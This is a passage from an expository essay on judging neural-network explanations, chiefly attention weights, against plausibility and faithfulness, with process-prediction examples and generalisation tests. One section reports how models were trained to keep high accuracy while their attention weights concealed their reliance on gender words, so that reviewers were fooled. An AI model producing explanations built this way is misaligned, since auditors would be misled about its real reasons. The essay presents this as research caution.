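A match raises the probability that the predictor is sound from 50% to 64%. It lowers the probability that the weights are faithful from 50% to 36%, because unfaithful weights match more often than faithful ones. If unfaithful weights matched only half the time, a match would raise the probability of soundness to 70% and leave the probability of faithfulness at 50%. If we already knew the weights were faithful, a match would raise the probability of soundness to 90%.

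A match can be evidence that a predictor is sound, though it may be weak evidence, so the claim that a match shows only what people expect is too strong in general. The strength of the evidence depends heavily on how often uninformative weights would have matched anyway. Researchers can estimate that rate, for example with untrained networks, but not from the match alone.

Wang and Wang (2022), in *A Unified Study of Machine Learning Explanation Evaluation Metrics*, describe a case where the match disappears even though the weights are faithful by any ordinary standard. They used a linear model that recognises handwritten digits. For each possible digit, the model multiplies every pixel by a coefficient and adds up the products, so the products account exactly for the score. At first, the pixel with the largest product always lay inside the box drawn around the digit, so the model scored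 100% on the pointing game. They then changed the coefficient of the top-left pixel so that it had the largest product for every digit. The pointing-game score fell to zero, but accuracy stayed at 79.51% because the change raised the scores of all ten digits by the same amount.

One could object that the corner pixel does not affect which digit is predicted, and that a better explanation would leave it out by showing only what favours one digit over another. But attention weights can also highlight an input that does not affect the prediction, and this can produce a false match. Every prefix at the second decision point in the loan process probably contains O_SENT, so a network could put its largest weight on that event while adding the same amount to the score of every possible next activity. An expert would approve of the weight, although the event did not favour one activity over another.

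### The reasons for relying on plausibility

Jin and colleagues list eight reasons people give for treating plausibility as a measure of a good explanation. Three of these reasons are that plausible explanations increase users' trust, improve the decisions users make with the model's help, and are easier to understand. The other five concern whether a match is any evidence about the predictor.

Two of the five reasons come from ordinary conversation. People judge each other's explanations by how reasonable they sound, so it seems natural to judge a model the same way. Jin and colleagues think this works between people because we assume that the reasons someone gives had something to do with the decision, and that good reasons usually accompany good decisions. Neither assumption automatically holds for a network. The first needs a test of faithfulness, and the second needs evidence that plausible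 explanations go with correct predictions. The causal argument counts against a third reason, that plausible explanations make a model more transparent.

The fourth is that a plausible explanation indicates that the model has learned the features people use. This comes closest to what process researchers claim, and Jin and colleagues call it "intuitive and reasonable". They agree that developers can improve a model by training it to use relevant features, and that its explanations may become more plausible as a result. But they object to choosing an explanation method because its output looks plausible, since this changes the explanation but not the model.

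That objection is weaker when a researcher has one network with one set of weights and checks them against the process. It applies fully when the researcher can choose how to read the weights, as with a transformer's many layers and heads. A researcher who tried several readings and reported the one that experts liked best would be selecting for plausibility, and the improvement would provide no information about the network.

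Wickramanayake and colleagues are somewhere in between, since they compared two networks but leaned towards one largely because its explanations made more sense.

### Do plausible explanations accompany correct predictions?

The remaining reason is that more plausible explanations indicate better predictions. Jin and colleagues tested a related question on brain scans. They used five networks that classify tumours as high or low grade with about 89% accuracy and differ only in their random starting values. They applied sixteen explanation methods to each network's predictions on 74 test scans, 370 predictions in all, to produce heat maps showing which parts of each scan mattered.

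Plausibility here was the share of highlighted features that lay inside the tumour outline people had drawn. Jin and colleagues counted an explanation as misleading if its plausibility was more than 0.75 above the probability the network gave to the true grade. Methods with more plausible explanations on average also tended to produce a larger share of misleading ones. The rank correlation was 0.84, where 1 would mean the two rankings of the sixteen methods were identical.

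This supports the warning against choosing a method by its plausibility, but some of the correlation follows from the definition of "misleading". An explanation with a plausibility below 0.75 cannot count as misleading, so a method that rarely highlights the tumour will produce few misleading explanations however bad it is. Jin and colleagues acknowledge that the sixteen methods also differ in faithfulness. They saw the same tendency among the five most faithful methods, but five were too few for a statistical test.

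The correlation also doesn't show whether a plausible explanation makes a correct prediction more likely. To find out, one would have to compare how plausible a single method's explanations are for right and wrong predictions. A method could produce many misleading explanations and still be useful if its explanations were even more plausible when the network was right.

The only evidence from the loan process is the few pairs of right and wrong predictions described earlier, whose explanations looked alike. If right and wrong predictions generally had similar explanations, finding a single explanation plausible would not help someone decide whether to believe the prediction.

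### What plausible explanations do to trust

People seem to believe a prediction more readily when its explanation is plausible. Jin and colleagues reanalysed a study in which 35 neurosurgeons each graded tumours in 25 scans. The surgeons gave their own judgement, saw the network's prediction with a heat map, and then made a final decision. They also rated from 0 to 10 how closely the highlighted area matched their clinical judgement. The average rating was 6.45 in the 649 decisions that agreed with the network and 3.82 in the 95 that didn't. After adjusting for the difficulty of each scan, Jin and colleagues estimate that a rating above 5 raised the rate of agreement from 77% to 94%.

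The heat map may not account for all of this. As Jin and colleagues note, there were only two grades to choose from, so a surgeon who agreed with the network may have reached the same conclusion independently. That surgeon would probably also find the highlighted area sensible, so the agreement could explain the high rating rather than result from it. Cases where the surgeon initially disagreed with the network would be more informative, because final agreement there means that the surgeon changed their judgement.

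Jin and colleagues cite earlier experiments with similar findings, including one by Nourani and colleagues with software that recognises activities in videos. They also cite Lakkaraju and Bastani's *"How do I fool you?"* as evidence that when people are looking for faults in a model, plausible explanations can hide what it wrongly learned.

The danger is that plausible explanations raise trust in right and wrong predictions alike. Jin and colleagues imagine a model that is 90% accurate and an explanation method that persuades doctors to accept another 5% of its predictions. If plausibility is unrelated to correctness, a tenth of those extra predictions are wrong, so the doctors accept wrong predictions in another 0.5% of cases and right ones in another 4.5%. Whether patients benefit overall depends on what the doctors would have decided otherwise.

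But there is a limit to the gain. Suppose an employee forecasts the next step correctly with probability $h$ and the model does so with probability $m$. The employee accepts a share $a$ of the model's predictions, and the acceptance has nothing to do with who is right. Their combined accuracy is

$$t = am + (1-a)h$$

This is an average of $m$ and $h$, so it can't exceed the larger of the two. The bank would do at least as well by always following whichever is more accurate.

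To do better than both, the employee has to accept right predictions more often than wrong ones. Let $r$ be the share of right predictions that the employee accepts and $w$ the share of wrong ones. When the model is the more accurate of the two, Jin and colleagues derive the condition

$$r > \frac{h(1-m)}{m(1-h)}\,w + \frac{m-h}{m(1-h)}$$

If the model is right 80% of the time and the employee 70%, and the employee accepts half of the wrong predictions, the employee must accept more than 71% of the right ones.

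Even an explanation that passes this test may be unfaithful. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a system that highlights random content words when its answer is right and random punctuation marks when it is wrong. Users would trust the nicer-looking explanations and make better decisions, although the highlights had nothing to do with how the system reached its answers. A user study can therefore show that explanations are useful without showing that they are accurate. That isn't enough when, for example, a judge relies on a prediction that a defendant will reoffend and believes that the explanation gives the model's actual reasons. A plausible but unfaithful explanation may then be the worst outcome.

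### Faithful weights that people misread

A second paper by Jacovi and Goldberg, *Aligning Faithful Interpretations with their Social Attribution* (2020), shows that faithfulness in a narrow sense doesn't remove the problem. They examine text classifiers in which a selector highlights some of the words and a predictor classifies the text using only those words. Because the highlighted words are provably the predictor's only input, researchers usually accept them as a faithful explanation.

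The selector could already have made the decision and encoded it in the highlights, for example by highlighting the beginning of the text for one answer and the end for another. Readers would still naturally assume that the predictor used the meaning of the words. To test for this, Jacovi and Goldberg trained a separate network to predict the classifier's decision from the positions of the highlights alone. On film reviews, it scored 69% for one classifier and 54% for another, against 50% for random guessing. On news articles in four categories, it scored between 35% and 42%, against 25% for random guessing.

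They don't claim that the predictors used this information, and some of it could have an innocent explanation, since different kinds of article may put their most informative words in different places. But the experiment shows that the pattern of a selection can carry information that isn't apparent from its content.

Attention weights could do the same in a process predictor. Suppose a network always puts most of its weight on the latest O_SENT. An expert will probably conclude that the network is basing its prediction on the offer. The network might instead be using the event's position in the prefix, which shows how many steps have followed it. That could be a sensible basis for a prediction, but the expert approved a different one.

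### What remains of plausibility

Some researchers defend plausibility because people have to be able to use explanations. *Unifying VXAI* (2025), a review of evaluation methods, still lists it as a desirable property because it makes explanations easier to accept and interpret. *Leveraging generative AI for human understanding* (2025) reports that users in a care setting could not understand technical explanations even when these were correct, and that none of the users wanted to know how the algorithm worked.

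Jin and colleagues accept that plausible features help people understand a prediction, but point out that other things do too. A highlighted patch on a photograph of a bee may mean nothing to a viewer until a caption says what it shows. The heavy weight on resource 112 in the loan log looks odd until someone explains the code. In any case, this defence is about communication. An explanation in familiar terms may serve a loan officer well, but an auditor needs something else to judge whether the predictor is sound.

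*From Plausible to Actionable* recommends allowing for several valid explanations when a task is ambiguous, instead of comparing the model with a single human answer. Predicting O_SENT_BACK seems to be such a task, since an expert could defend putting weight on either the offer or the calls that followed it. Accepting both answers would be fairer to the models, but it would also make a match more likely to occur by chance and therefore weaker as evidence.

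Jin and colleagues do allow plausibility to be used as a signal, provided researchers first test whether the explanations are faithful and then measure how closely plausibility is related to whatever they want to detect, such as wrong predictions or bias. For a process predictor, experts could rate explanations of held-out cases without knowing which predictions were right. If the right predictions received clearly higher ratings, a loan officer would have a reason to be more careful with an implausible explanation. The result would apply to cases like those in the test, and a predictor that relied on leaked information could still pass.

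Faithfulness can be required as a matter of degree. Jacovi and Goldberg expect that no explanation will be perfectly faithful, because every explanation simplifies the model. They ask researchers to measure how faithful a method is for a particular model and task, or for a particular group of inputs. Attention weights might be faithful for predictions made after A_PREACCEPTED but not for those made during the follow-up calls. Where such a measurement showed that the weights were faithful, it would remove one of the two unknowns, and a match in the invented example would then raise the probability of a sound predictor to 90% instead of 64%.

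## The case that a match counts once the weights are shown to matter

Some researchers accept that a match is weak evidence while nobody knows whether the weights are faithful, but they think experiments can settle that question for a given model. The experimenter changes the weights, or removes the inputs with the largest ones, and measures how much the predictions change. If the weights matter, these researchers count a match as evidence that the predictor is sound. The experiments come from a dispute in language processing that began in 2019.

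The models in that dispute mostly classified texts. A recurrent network read the words in both directions and produced a hidden state for each word. An attention layer gave each state a weight, and a final layer turned the weighted sum into a prediction. This design is close to that of the loan predictors built on RETAIN, which use events instead of words, except that each hidden state in the text models already mixes in information from other words.

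### Would other weights give the same prediction?

Jain and Wallace opened the dispute in February 2019 with *Attention is not Explanation*. They reasoned that if attention weights are faithful, the weights should agree with other measures of a word's importance, and changing them should change the predictions. They tested both ideas on film reviews, news articles, tweets and hospital discharge notes, and on tasks where a model answers questions about a text or judges whether one sentence follows from another.

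For the first idea, they used two measures of a word's importance. The gradient is how fast the prediction changes as the word's input changes slightly, with the attention weights held fixed. The leave-one-out measure is how far the prediction moves when the word is deleted. They compared the word rankings from these measures with the ranking from attention, using Kendall's τ, which is 1 for identical rankings and 0 for unrelated ones. Across the datasets, average agreement with attention ran from 0.08 to 0.47 for the gradient and from 0.05 to 0.44 for leave-one-out. The gradient and leave-one-out usually agreed better with each other than with attention.

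When Jain and Wallace replaced the recurrent network with a layer that processes each word separately, attention's agreement with the gradient rose to between 0.48 and 0.84. They suspect that agreement was lower with the recurrent network because it mixes information across words.

Kendall's τ compares entire rankings, including the many words that hardly matter. Jain and Wallace concede that attention may agree well with the other measures on the top few words. That agreement would be enough for a match, which concerns only the events with the highest attention weights.

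The second idea needs one distance for predictions and another for weights. Total variation distance (TVD) is half the sum of the absolute differences between two sets of probabilities, so it runs from 0 to 1:

$$\text{TVD}(\hat y_1, \hat y_2) = \frac{1}{2}\sum_i |\hat y_{1i} - \hat y_{2i}|$$

Jensen-Shannon divergence (JSD) compares each set of weights with the average of the two, $m = (\alpha_1 + \alpha_2)/2$:

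$$\text{JSD}(\alpha_1, \alpha_2) = \frac{1}{2}\sum_i \alpha_{1i} \ln\frac{\alpha_{1i}}{m_i} + \frac{1}{2}\sum_i \alpha_{2i} \ln\frac{\alpha_{2i}}{m_i}$$

It is 0 for identical weights and cannot exceed $\ln 2$, about 0.69. The three-event loan example from the first section shows how the two can differ. The first row below has the original weights, and each of the other rows swaps two of them.

| A_PREACCEPTED | O_SENT | Previous call | Probability of another call | JSD | TVD |
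|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.090 | 0.665 | 0.245 | 0.61 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.665 | 0.090 | 0.245 | 0.61 | 0.25 | 0 |
| 0.090 | 0.245 | 0.665 | 0.95 | 0.10 | 0.34 |

The first swap moves the largest weight to a different event but does not change the prediction, because the two events have the same value vector. The second swap changes the weights less but changes the prediction a lot.

Jain and Wallace shuffled the weights on each text 100 times and recorded the median change in the prediction. This median was often tiny, even for texts where one word had most of the weight. They then searched for weights that differed as much as possible from the originals, measured by JSD, while keeping the prediction within a TVD of 0.01 of the original (0.05 for question answering). For many texts, the JSD came close to its maximum of 0.69. In one negative film review, moving the weight from "waste" to "was"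 left the prediction effectively unchanged.

One exception was a model that recognised diabetes from discharge notes. Changing its attention weights did change the prediction, probably because a few words in such notes are decisive. So the result depends on the task, and even on the class that the model predicts. Jain and Wallace also acknowledge that the model's own attention layer might be very unlikely to produce the weights they found.

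### Removing the heaviest inputs

In June 2019, Serrano and Smith tested a narrower claim in *Is Attention Interpretable?*, that the weights at least rank the inputs to the attention layer correctly. They set selected weights to zero, rescaled the rest to sum to one, and checked whether the model's decision changed. They did not change the hidden states, so their test ignores any mixing that happened before the attention layer. They call this the lowest standard that attention might be expected to meet.

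In the loan example, removing O_SENT, the event with the highest attention weight, raises the probability of another call, so the decision stays the same. Removing the previous call lowers that probability to 0.27 and flips the decision. Someone who removes events in order of weight therefore needs two removals to flip the decision, even though one is enough.

Serrano and Smith tested models that sort questions by topic and reviews by rating. Removing the item with the most attention weight usually had more effect than removing a random one. But in the recurrent models with attention over sentences, for 84% to 90% of the texts, neither removal changed the decision. For only 8% to 12%, removing the heaviest sentence changed the decision and removing a random one did not.

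Redundancy may be part of the reason. A question about sport can have several sentences that each reveal the topic, so the model can do without any one of them. The same would be true of a loan case with four similar follow-up calls, and it would be wrong to conclude that the model ignores calls.

They therefore removed items one at a time until the decision flipped, following either the order given by attention or one based on gradients. Attention usually beat a random order. But in every model whose network mixed information between words or sentences, the gradient order flipped the decision first at least 1.6 times as often as the attention order did. In models without mixing, attention did about as well as the gradient, or better. This is mildly encouraging for the loan predictors of Wickramanayake and colleagues, which also apply their weights to unmixed event vectors, although they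 still use recurrent networks to compute those weights.

### Four tests from the defence

Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019) replied in August with *Attention is not not Explanation*. They accepted the comparison with gradients but criticized the search for alternative weights. Jain and Wallace had detached the weights from the network that computes them and searched for new ones separately for each text, so no trained model had produced the alternatives. An average review in one of the datasets has 179 words, and the model reduces it to a single number, so it is unsurprising that many sets of weights give the same number. Wiegreffe and Pinter also argued that attention offers *an* explanation, and that the existence of another does not refute it.

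They proposed four tests and ran them on two-class tasks. The scores below are F1 scores, which combine the share of a model's positive predictions that are right with the share of actual positives it finds. A perfect score is 1.

| Network and weights | Diabetes | Anaemia | Review sentences | Full reviews |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LSTM, learned weights | 0.775 | 0.938 | 0.831 | 0.902 |
| LSTM, equal weights | 0.706 | 0.899 | 0.822 | 0.879 |
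| Simple network, equal weights | 0.404 | 0.873 | 0.812 | 0.863 |
| Simple network, its own weights | 0.699 | 0.920 | 0.817 | 0.888 |
| Simple network, the LSTM's weights | 0.753 | 0.931 | 0.824 | 0.905 |
| Simple network, an adversary's weights | 0.503 | 0.932 | 0.592 | 0.700 |

If a model does just as well when every word has the same weight, there is little point in reading the learned weights. On two news tasks the difference was under 0.01, so Wiegreffe and Pinter dropped both tasks from their later tests. However, the test shows only that a network can do without attention. Another network trained with attention may still depend on it.

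Wiegreffe and Pinter trained eight models that differed only in their random starting values, to see how much attention weights vary by chance. The weights were surprisingly stable on the review sentences but varied a great deal for patients without diabetes, which makes the odd weights Jain and Wallace had found for those patients less impressive. It also means that a match reported from one training run might not appear in the next.

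A simple network that looks at each word in isolation did better on all four tasks with the LSTM's attention weights than with weights it learned itself. The LSTM's weights evidently mark words that are useful for the task, but this result doesn't show whether the LSTM itself relied on those words. A more recent version of the test comes closer to showing this. In *Evaluating Explainable AI Attribution Methods in Neural Machine Translation* (2026), a student model learned to reproduce a teacher model's translations with the help of different explanations of the teacher, and attention weights were among the most helpful.

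**A trained adversary.** Finally, they trained whole models to copy the original's predictions while keeping their attention weights as different as possible. The training minimised

$$\text{TVD}(\hat y_a, \hat y_b) - \lambda \, \text{KL}(\alpha_a \parallel \alpha_b)$$

where $b$ is the original model, $a$ the adversary, KL a related measure of how far apart two sets of weights are, and $\lambda$ the strength of the push. On all four tasks they obtained adversaries with an average JSD above 0.4, an average TVD below 0.04 and F1 scores about equal to the original's. Jain and Wallace were therefore right that very different weights can go with the same predictions, even in a real trained model.

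The simple network did poorly with the adversaries' weights, except on anaemia. Wiegreffe and Pinter conclude that ordinary attention learns something about the data that an adversary's weights lack. Their comparison is fair for the reviews but less fair for diabetes, because the adversary they used there came from a stronger setting of $\lambda$, at which its own F1 score had already dropped to 0.690.

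*Revisiting Attention Weights as Explanations from an Information Theoretic Perspective* (2022) applied the same adversarial training to question answering and sentence inference but did not get different attention weights.

### Weights trained to mislead

Pruthi, Gupta and colleagues (2019) showed in *Learning to Deceive with Attention-Based Explanations* that a developer can train a model whose attention weights don't reveal which words it uses. They trained models to tell surgeons from other physicians by their biographies, using a sample where gender was a strong clue. In training, they penalised attention to words such as "she" and "Mr". In a recurrent model, the share of attention on those words fell from 50% to under 0.1%, while accuracy stayed at 96.4%. A model that never saw the gender words reached only 93.3%, so the penalised model was still using them.

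Three graduate students looked at biographies with words highlighted according to their attention weights. They thought gender had influenced 66% of the predictions when they saw the original weights, and none when they saw the manipulated ones. They still rated the manipulated highlights 2.67 out of 4 for trustworthiness, compared with 3.00 for the originals.

The recurrent network had passed the information to neighbouring words before attention was applied. In a related task, where pronouns alone determined the label, Pruthi and colleagues set the remaining attention on the pronouns to zero, and the model was still right more than 99% of the time.

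Ordinary training has no such penalty, so this doesn't show that process predictors' attention patterns are misleading. But a bank that buys a predictor and checks its attention against the process would need to know how the vendor trained it.

### The position at its strongest

By 2020 each side had counterexamples to the other's claims. Jacovi and Goldberg traced the disagreement to unstated assumptions. Jain and Wallace assume that a model that makes similar decisions on similar inputs has reasoned similarly, so one prediction should not have two different explanations. Wiegreffe and Pinter rely more on the assumption that two models with the same predictions reason alike. Removal tests depend on the assumption that each part of the input contributes independently, which redundant sentences or calls violate. Because no explanation method is likely to satisfy all of these assumptions everywhere,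 Jacovi and Goldberg want researchers to measure how faithful a method is on each task.

On this view, a researcher can test the attention weights in one loan predictor without deciding whether attention is an explanation in general. They first train a version with equal weights and stop if it predicts just as well, because the learned weights aren't needed. Otherwise, they retrain the original with several seeds and keep only the matches that recur. They then remove events in order of weight and compare the effect on the predictions with that of other removal orders. A match counts only at the decision points where the weights do well in this comparison.

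Tests can make a match stronger evidence even if they don't prove that the weights are faithful. In the invented example from the previous section, if tests had first raised the probability that the weights are faithful from 50% to 80%, a match would raise the probability that the predictor is sound to 78% instead of 64%.

I think this is the most reasonable of the positions so far, but a lot depends on which test the weights have passed.

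### Some influence, or the reason?

One objection is that these tests can show that the weights influence the prediction without showing that the heaviest event is the reason for it. In the three-event example, swapping the weights on O_SENT and the previous call moves the prediction by 0.34, which passes such a test, yet O_SENT counts against the predicted call.

A defender can answer that this was the wrong test, and that removing O_SENT would have exposed the problem immediately. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) gives a definition that fits this reply. It calls an explanation faithful, relative to a set of interventions and a tolerance, if the importance scores predict the observed effects of those interventions to within the tolerance. The weights in the example fail because they wrongly predict that O_SENT has the largest effect in favour of the call.

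The same definition requires that training has prepared the model for the altered inputs. This requirement is hard to meet with event logs. Deleting O_SENT and keeping the follow-up call creates a case that the bank's process should never produce, and an odd prediction for such a case tells us little about ordinary ones. Changing the date of the offer or the employee who sent it would be safer.

Once someone has measured the effect of every event, however, they could compare those effects with the known process directly, without using attention. The weights would then be useful only as a substitute that takes less computation, checked against the measured effects on a sample of cases and then used on the rest.

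### Transformers in 2025 and 2026

Most of the 2019 experiments used recurrent networks with one set of attention weights per text. Transformers have many heads and layers, and recent work gives more reasons to distrust a simple average of the weights across them.

Language models put a lot of attention on the first token of a text (a token is a word or part of a word). Barbero, Arroyo and colleagues (2025), in *Why do LLMs attend to the first token?*, argue that this keeps the model from mixing information too much. The first token's meaning has little to do with it. Every case in the loan log begins with A_SUBMITTED, so a process transformer that did the same would put a lot of weight on that event, which looks relevant.

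Removal doesn't necessarily solve this. *Contribution Weights* (2026) leaves such tokens out of its removal tests because deleting them distorts the comparison between measures of importance. Removing an event could therefore have a large measured effect for reasons unrelated to the event's content.

In *Attention Degradation, Function Token Anchoring, and the Limits of Attention-Based Intervention*, Dangal and Shakya (2026) raised attention to articles, prepositions and punctuation by 16% to 24% in small language models. Two models showed no significant improvement. In a third, gains at short distances and losses at longer ones cancelled out. A fourth got worse, but they tested it with only two seeds. They conclude that average attention describes a computation but does not cause it.

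That goes further than the experiment allows. Training has already adjusted the weights to predict well, so extra attention may not improve the predictions even if attention matters a lot. Dangal and Shakya also confirmed the increase only for tokens five positions apart, and they note that the increase may have failed at longer distances.

*When Does Routing Become Interpretable?* (2026) reports a related result in networks that give weights to their own earlier layers instead of to past tokens. One source had less than half the weight of another but five times its effect.

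Individual heads seem to be better evidence than averages if researchers select them by intervention. In *Causal Localization of Evidence Effects in Transformers*, Li, Khargonekar and Shen (2026) varied how often two symbols appeared in a prompt and measured how the counts shifted a model's preference between two answers. Removing between 1 and 12 selected heads eliminated 65.5% to 91.6% of that shift. The selected heads also influenced answers to ordinary-language questions about which of two states had more reports in its favour.

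*Mechanistic Interpretability of Structure-Aware Numerical Reasoning in LLaMA 3.1 8B* (2026) combines the two kinds of evidence in one score. It multiplies a head's measured effect on the prediction by the attention weight on a token and by the length of that token's value vector. In the loan example, including the value vector would help by ranking the previous call first, with a score of 0.245 × 5, or about 1.2, against 0.67 for O_SENT. But a length has no sign, so the score would still not show that O_SENT counts against the call.

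The best evidence that attention can work as a cheap substitute comes from Cohen-Wang, Chuang and Madry (2025), in *Learning to Attribute with Attention*. They wanted to know which parts of a supplied text a language model had used in its answer. For 2,000 training examples they removed random parts of the input, 32 times each, and recorded how the probability of the original answer changed. From these results they learned one coefficient $\theta_{\ell h}$ for each head $h$ in each layer $\ell$. The score for part $i$ of a new text is then

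$$w_i = \sum_{\ell,h} \theta_{\ell h}\, a_{\ell h}(i)$$

where $a_{\ell h}(i)$ is the attention that the head gives to that part. Scoring a new text takes no further removals.

These scores predicted the effects of removal about as well as methods that repeat the removals for every new text. A plain average over heads did poorly for Phi-3.5-mini and better for other models. Coefficients learned on a general dataset worked nearly as well as those learned on the task itself, so the heads' usefulness seems fairly stable.

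One could do the same with a process transformer by learning the coefficients from a sample of prefixes and comparing the resulting scores with the known process. The removal results would also determine how to interpret the many attention heads before any expert saw the output, so nobody could choose an interpretation because it looked plausible.

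## The case for testing the predictor's behaviour instead

The experiments in the last section try to establish which events a predictor uses. Some researchers consider this unnecessary. In their view, a predictor is sound if its predictions follow the regularities of the process in new cases, and anyone can check that from the predictions alone. They would test the predictor on cases it would get wrong if it relied on memorised sequences or coincidences, and count the errors.

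Such cases are hard to find in an event log, which records only what happened, not what else the process allowed. For example, a bank may permit three checks in any order, although only five of the six orders occur in its log. A predictor should treat the sixth order as normal if it has learned the rule, but not if it has memorised the log.

### Withholding a permitted sequence

Peeperkorn, vanden Broucke and De Weerdt (2022) built a test on this idea in *Can recurrent neural networks learn process model structure?* They designed the processes themselves, so they knew every permitted sequence. For each process they simulated a log with an average of 100 cases per variant. They then removed all the cases of one variant, trained an LSTM on the prefixes of the remaining cases, and used it to generate a new log the same size as the original.

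To generate a case, the network begins with a start marker and computes a probability for each activity. A program draws one activity at random according to these probabilities, adds it to the prefix and runs the network again, until it draws an end marker. Peeperkorn and colleagues repeated the whole experiment until they had withheld every variant once.

They scored the generated log with three measures. Let $O$ be the original log, $T$ the training log, $H$ the withheld cases and $S$ the generated log. For any log $L$, $|L|$ is the number of cases in it and $n_L(v)$ is the number of those cases with the sequence $v$. Each sum runs over every sequence that occurs in any of the logs.

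$$\text{Fitness} = \frac{1}{|T|} \sum_{v} \min\big(n_T(v),\, n_S(v)\big)$$

$$\text{Precision} = \frac{1}{|S|} \sum_{v} \min\big(n_O(v),\, n_S(v)\big)$$

$$\text{Generalisation} = \frac{1}{|H|} \sum_{v} \min\big(n_H(v),\, n_S(v)\big)$$

Fitness is the share of the training log that the network reproduces. Precision is the share of the generated log that also belongs to the original log, and generalisation is the share of the withheld cases that reappear. Each measure uses the smaller of a variant's counts in the two logs being compared, so surplus copies of a variant do not raise the score.

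In an invented example, a bank checks a customer's identity, income and employer in any order, and the original log has 10 cases of each of the six orders. Withholding one order leaves 50 training cases. The trained network then generates 60 cases:

| Sequence | Original log | Generated log | Smaller number |
|---|---|---|---|
| Order 1 | 10 | 12 | 10 |
| Order 2 | 10 | 11 | 10 |
| Order 3 | 10 | 11 | 10 |
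| Order 4 | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| Order 5 | 10 | 9 | 9 |
| Withheld order | 10 | 2 | 2 |
| Sequences with a check missing | 0 | 5 | 0 |

Fitness is 49/50, or 0.98. Precision is 51/60, or 0.85, and generalisation is 2/10, or 0.2.

A network that had memorised the five training orders and produced each one 12 times would have a fitness of 1, a precision of 0.83 and a generalisation of 0. If the process had 120 orders, the memorising network's precision would rise to 0.99, because the missing order would be a small part of the log. High fitness and precision are therefore no evidence that a network has learned the rule.

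### What the networks learned

The simplest parallel process in the study has five activities that can occur in any order between a fixed beginning and a fixed end, which gives 120 variants. Peeperkorn and colleagues first chose the network's settings as most researchers do, by measuring its error in predicting the next event on prefixes set aside from training. The resulting network scored 0.96 for fitness, 0.95 for precision and 0.00 for generalisation.

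They then trained a network of the same size with two measures against overfitting. Regularisation penalises large weights, and dropout ignores a random part of the network's units (here 40%) during training. Fitness and precision slipped to 0.94, and generalisation rose to 0.84. The same two sets of settings gave these results on all six processes:

| Process | Fitness, tuned for accuracy | Precision | Generalisation | Fitness, stronger regularisation | Precision | Generalisation |
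|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Five parallel activities | 0.96 | 0.95 | 0.00 | 0.94 | 0.94 | 0.84 |
| Seven independent choices | 0.94 | 0.94 | 0.80 | 0.94 | 0.94 | 0.92 |
| Eight choices, the first fixing the last | 0.95 | 0.94 | 0.04 | 0.94 | 0.94 | 0.92 |
| Three choices of one activity or both | 0.93 | 0.92 | 0.66 | 0.92 | 0.92 | 0.71 |
| Two parallel paths of four and five activities | 0.95 | 0.94 | 0.07 | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.67 |
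| Three loops | 0.87 | 0.86 | 0.75 | 0.86 | 0.85 | 0.86 |

Even a perfect network would not score 1, because the number of cases per variant varies by chance. If both logs are random draws with about 100 cases of each variant, the expected score is about 0.94. The regularised networks were therefore close to the ceiling on the two processes made up of choices between single activities. The score of 0.84 on the first process is also a better result than it would be if a perfect network could score 1.

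As with these six designs, scores were low on eleven randomly generated processes, where generalisation ranged from 0.07 to 0.34 for networks tuned for accuracy and from 0.58 to 0.79 for regularised ones. Peeperkorn and colleagues had expected more parallel work to make the task harder, but found no such relationship. When they withheld more variants at once, generalisation fell sharply even with regularisation.

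They also counted each distinct sequence once, however often it appeared. On the first process, the network tuned for accuracy produced the withheld order at least once in only 16% of the runs, and the regularised network did so in every run. But only 59% of the regularised network's distinct sequences were permitted, compared with 98% before. It still produced the withheld order much more often than the forbidden sequences. In a typical generated log of 12,000 cases, the withheld order appeared at least 84 times, and the forbidden sequences appeared fewer than ten times each on average.

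The better settings in Peeperkorn and colleagues' experiments used stronger regularisation and dropout, which slightly lowered accuracy on average, so a developer who selects for accuracy will tend to reject them. The researchers chose these settings by scoring networks on the withheld variants of the first process. A bank cannot do this, because it doesn't have the permitted sequences missing from its log. The researchers' earlier workshop paper, *Can deep neural networks learn process model structure?* (2022), had already found high fitness and precision but weak generalisation with little or no protection against overfitting.

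### Was the network wrong?

Peeperkorn and colleagues call withholding a single variant a very lenient test, since nearly the whole log remains, but the test is strict in one respect. Suppose the five parallel activities are a, b, c, d and e, and the withheld order is abcde. The only other order that begins with abc is abced, which is still in the training log. So in all of the roughly 100 training cases that begin with abc, the next activity is e. A network that gives d a probability of zero after abc matches its training log. To pass the test, it has to predict that d can also come next, despite those 100 cases, by generalising from the flexible order in the rest of the log.

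An analyst who had only the log might well suspect a rule against abcde. If the bank had such a rule, the memorising network would be right and the regularised one wrong. Peeperkorn and colleagues can call the memorising network's behaviour a failure because they know the process, but the network had no access to that knowledge.

Generalisation was 0.80 with seven independent choices and 0.04 when the first choice fixed the last, but input length may explain much of this gap. The networks for the independent choices received only the last six events of a 19-event trace, while those for the dependent choices received up to 18. A network that never receives the whole sequence has little chance to memorise it. The regularised network's 0.92 also shows that an LSTM can learn the long-range dependency.

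### Repeated prefixes in ordinary tests

The usual way of testing next-activity prediction would not have exposed the memorising network. In *A Discussion on Generalization in Next-Activity Prediction*, Abb, Pfeiffer and colleagues (2023) divided five public logs, including BPIC 2012, into training and test sets. They kept each case whole, which is stricter than shuffling prefixes as Wickramanayake and colleagues did. Even so, more than 80% of the test prefixes had the same activities in the same order as some training prefix, and in two of the logs the figure was close to 100%.

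This happens because different cases begin the same way. Every loan application starts with A_SUBMITTED and A_PARTLYSUBMITTED, and many continue identically for several more steps. Withholding whole variants doesn't solve the problem, because a withheld variant shares most of its short prefixes with others.

Abb and colleagues then built a predictor that relies almost entirely on memorization. If a prefix occurred in training, it predicts the most common continuation. Otherwise it predicts the activity that most often follows the last one. They compared it with the Multi-Perspective Process Network (MPPN), a neural network that also uses attributes such as resources and times. The two were equally accurate on the logs with almost complete overlap, and the network was only a few percentage points ahead on the others. Abb and colleagues note that this lead may come from the extra attributes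 rather than from better handling of new sequences.

They also calculated the highest accuracy any predictor could reach from the order of activities alone, which is limited because identical prefixes can continue in different ways. On a helpdesk log, this limit is below 80%. Accuracy alone therefore can't show whether a predictor is good, since a good one can score low and a lookup table can score high.

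Abb and colleagues raise the possibility that memorising is good enough when new cases repeat old ones this often. For a stable process, a lookup table may be all the bank needs. Even then, the bank would not know how the predictor will behave once staff, rules or customers change.

### Predictions from unseen prefixes

The same group later ran the tests needed to address this criticism. In *Learning from the Data to Predict the Process*, Pfeiffer, Abb and colleagues (2025) simulated logs of 10,000 cases and made sure every test prefix was new in one specified way. They compared the MPPN with an LSTM that takes only activities as input. The table shows accuracy on training and test prefixes for six of their more complex scenarios.

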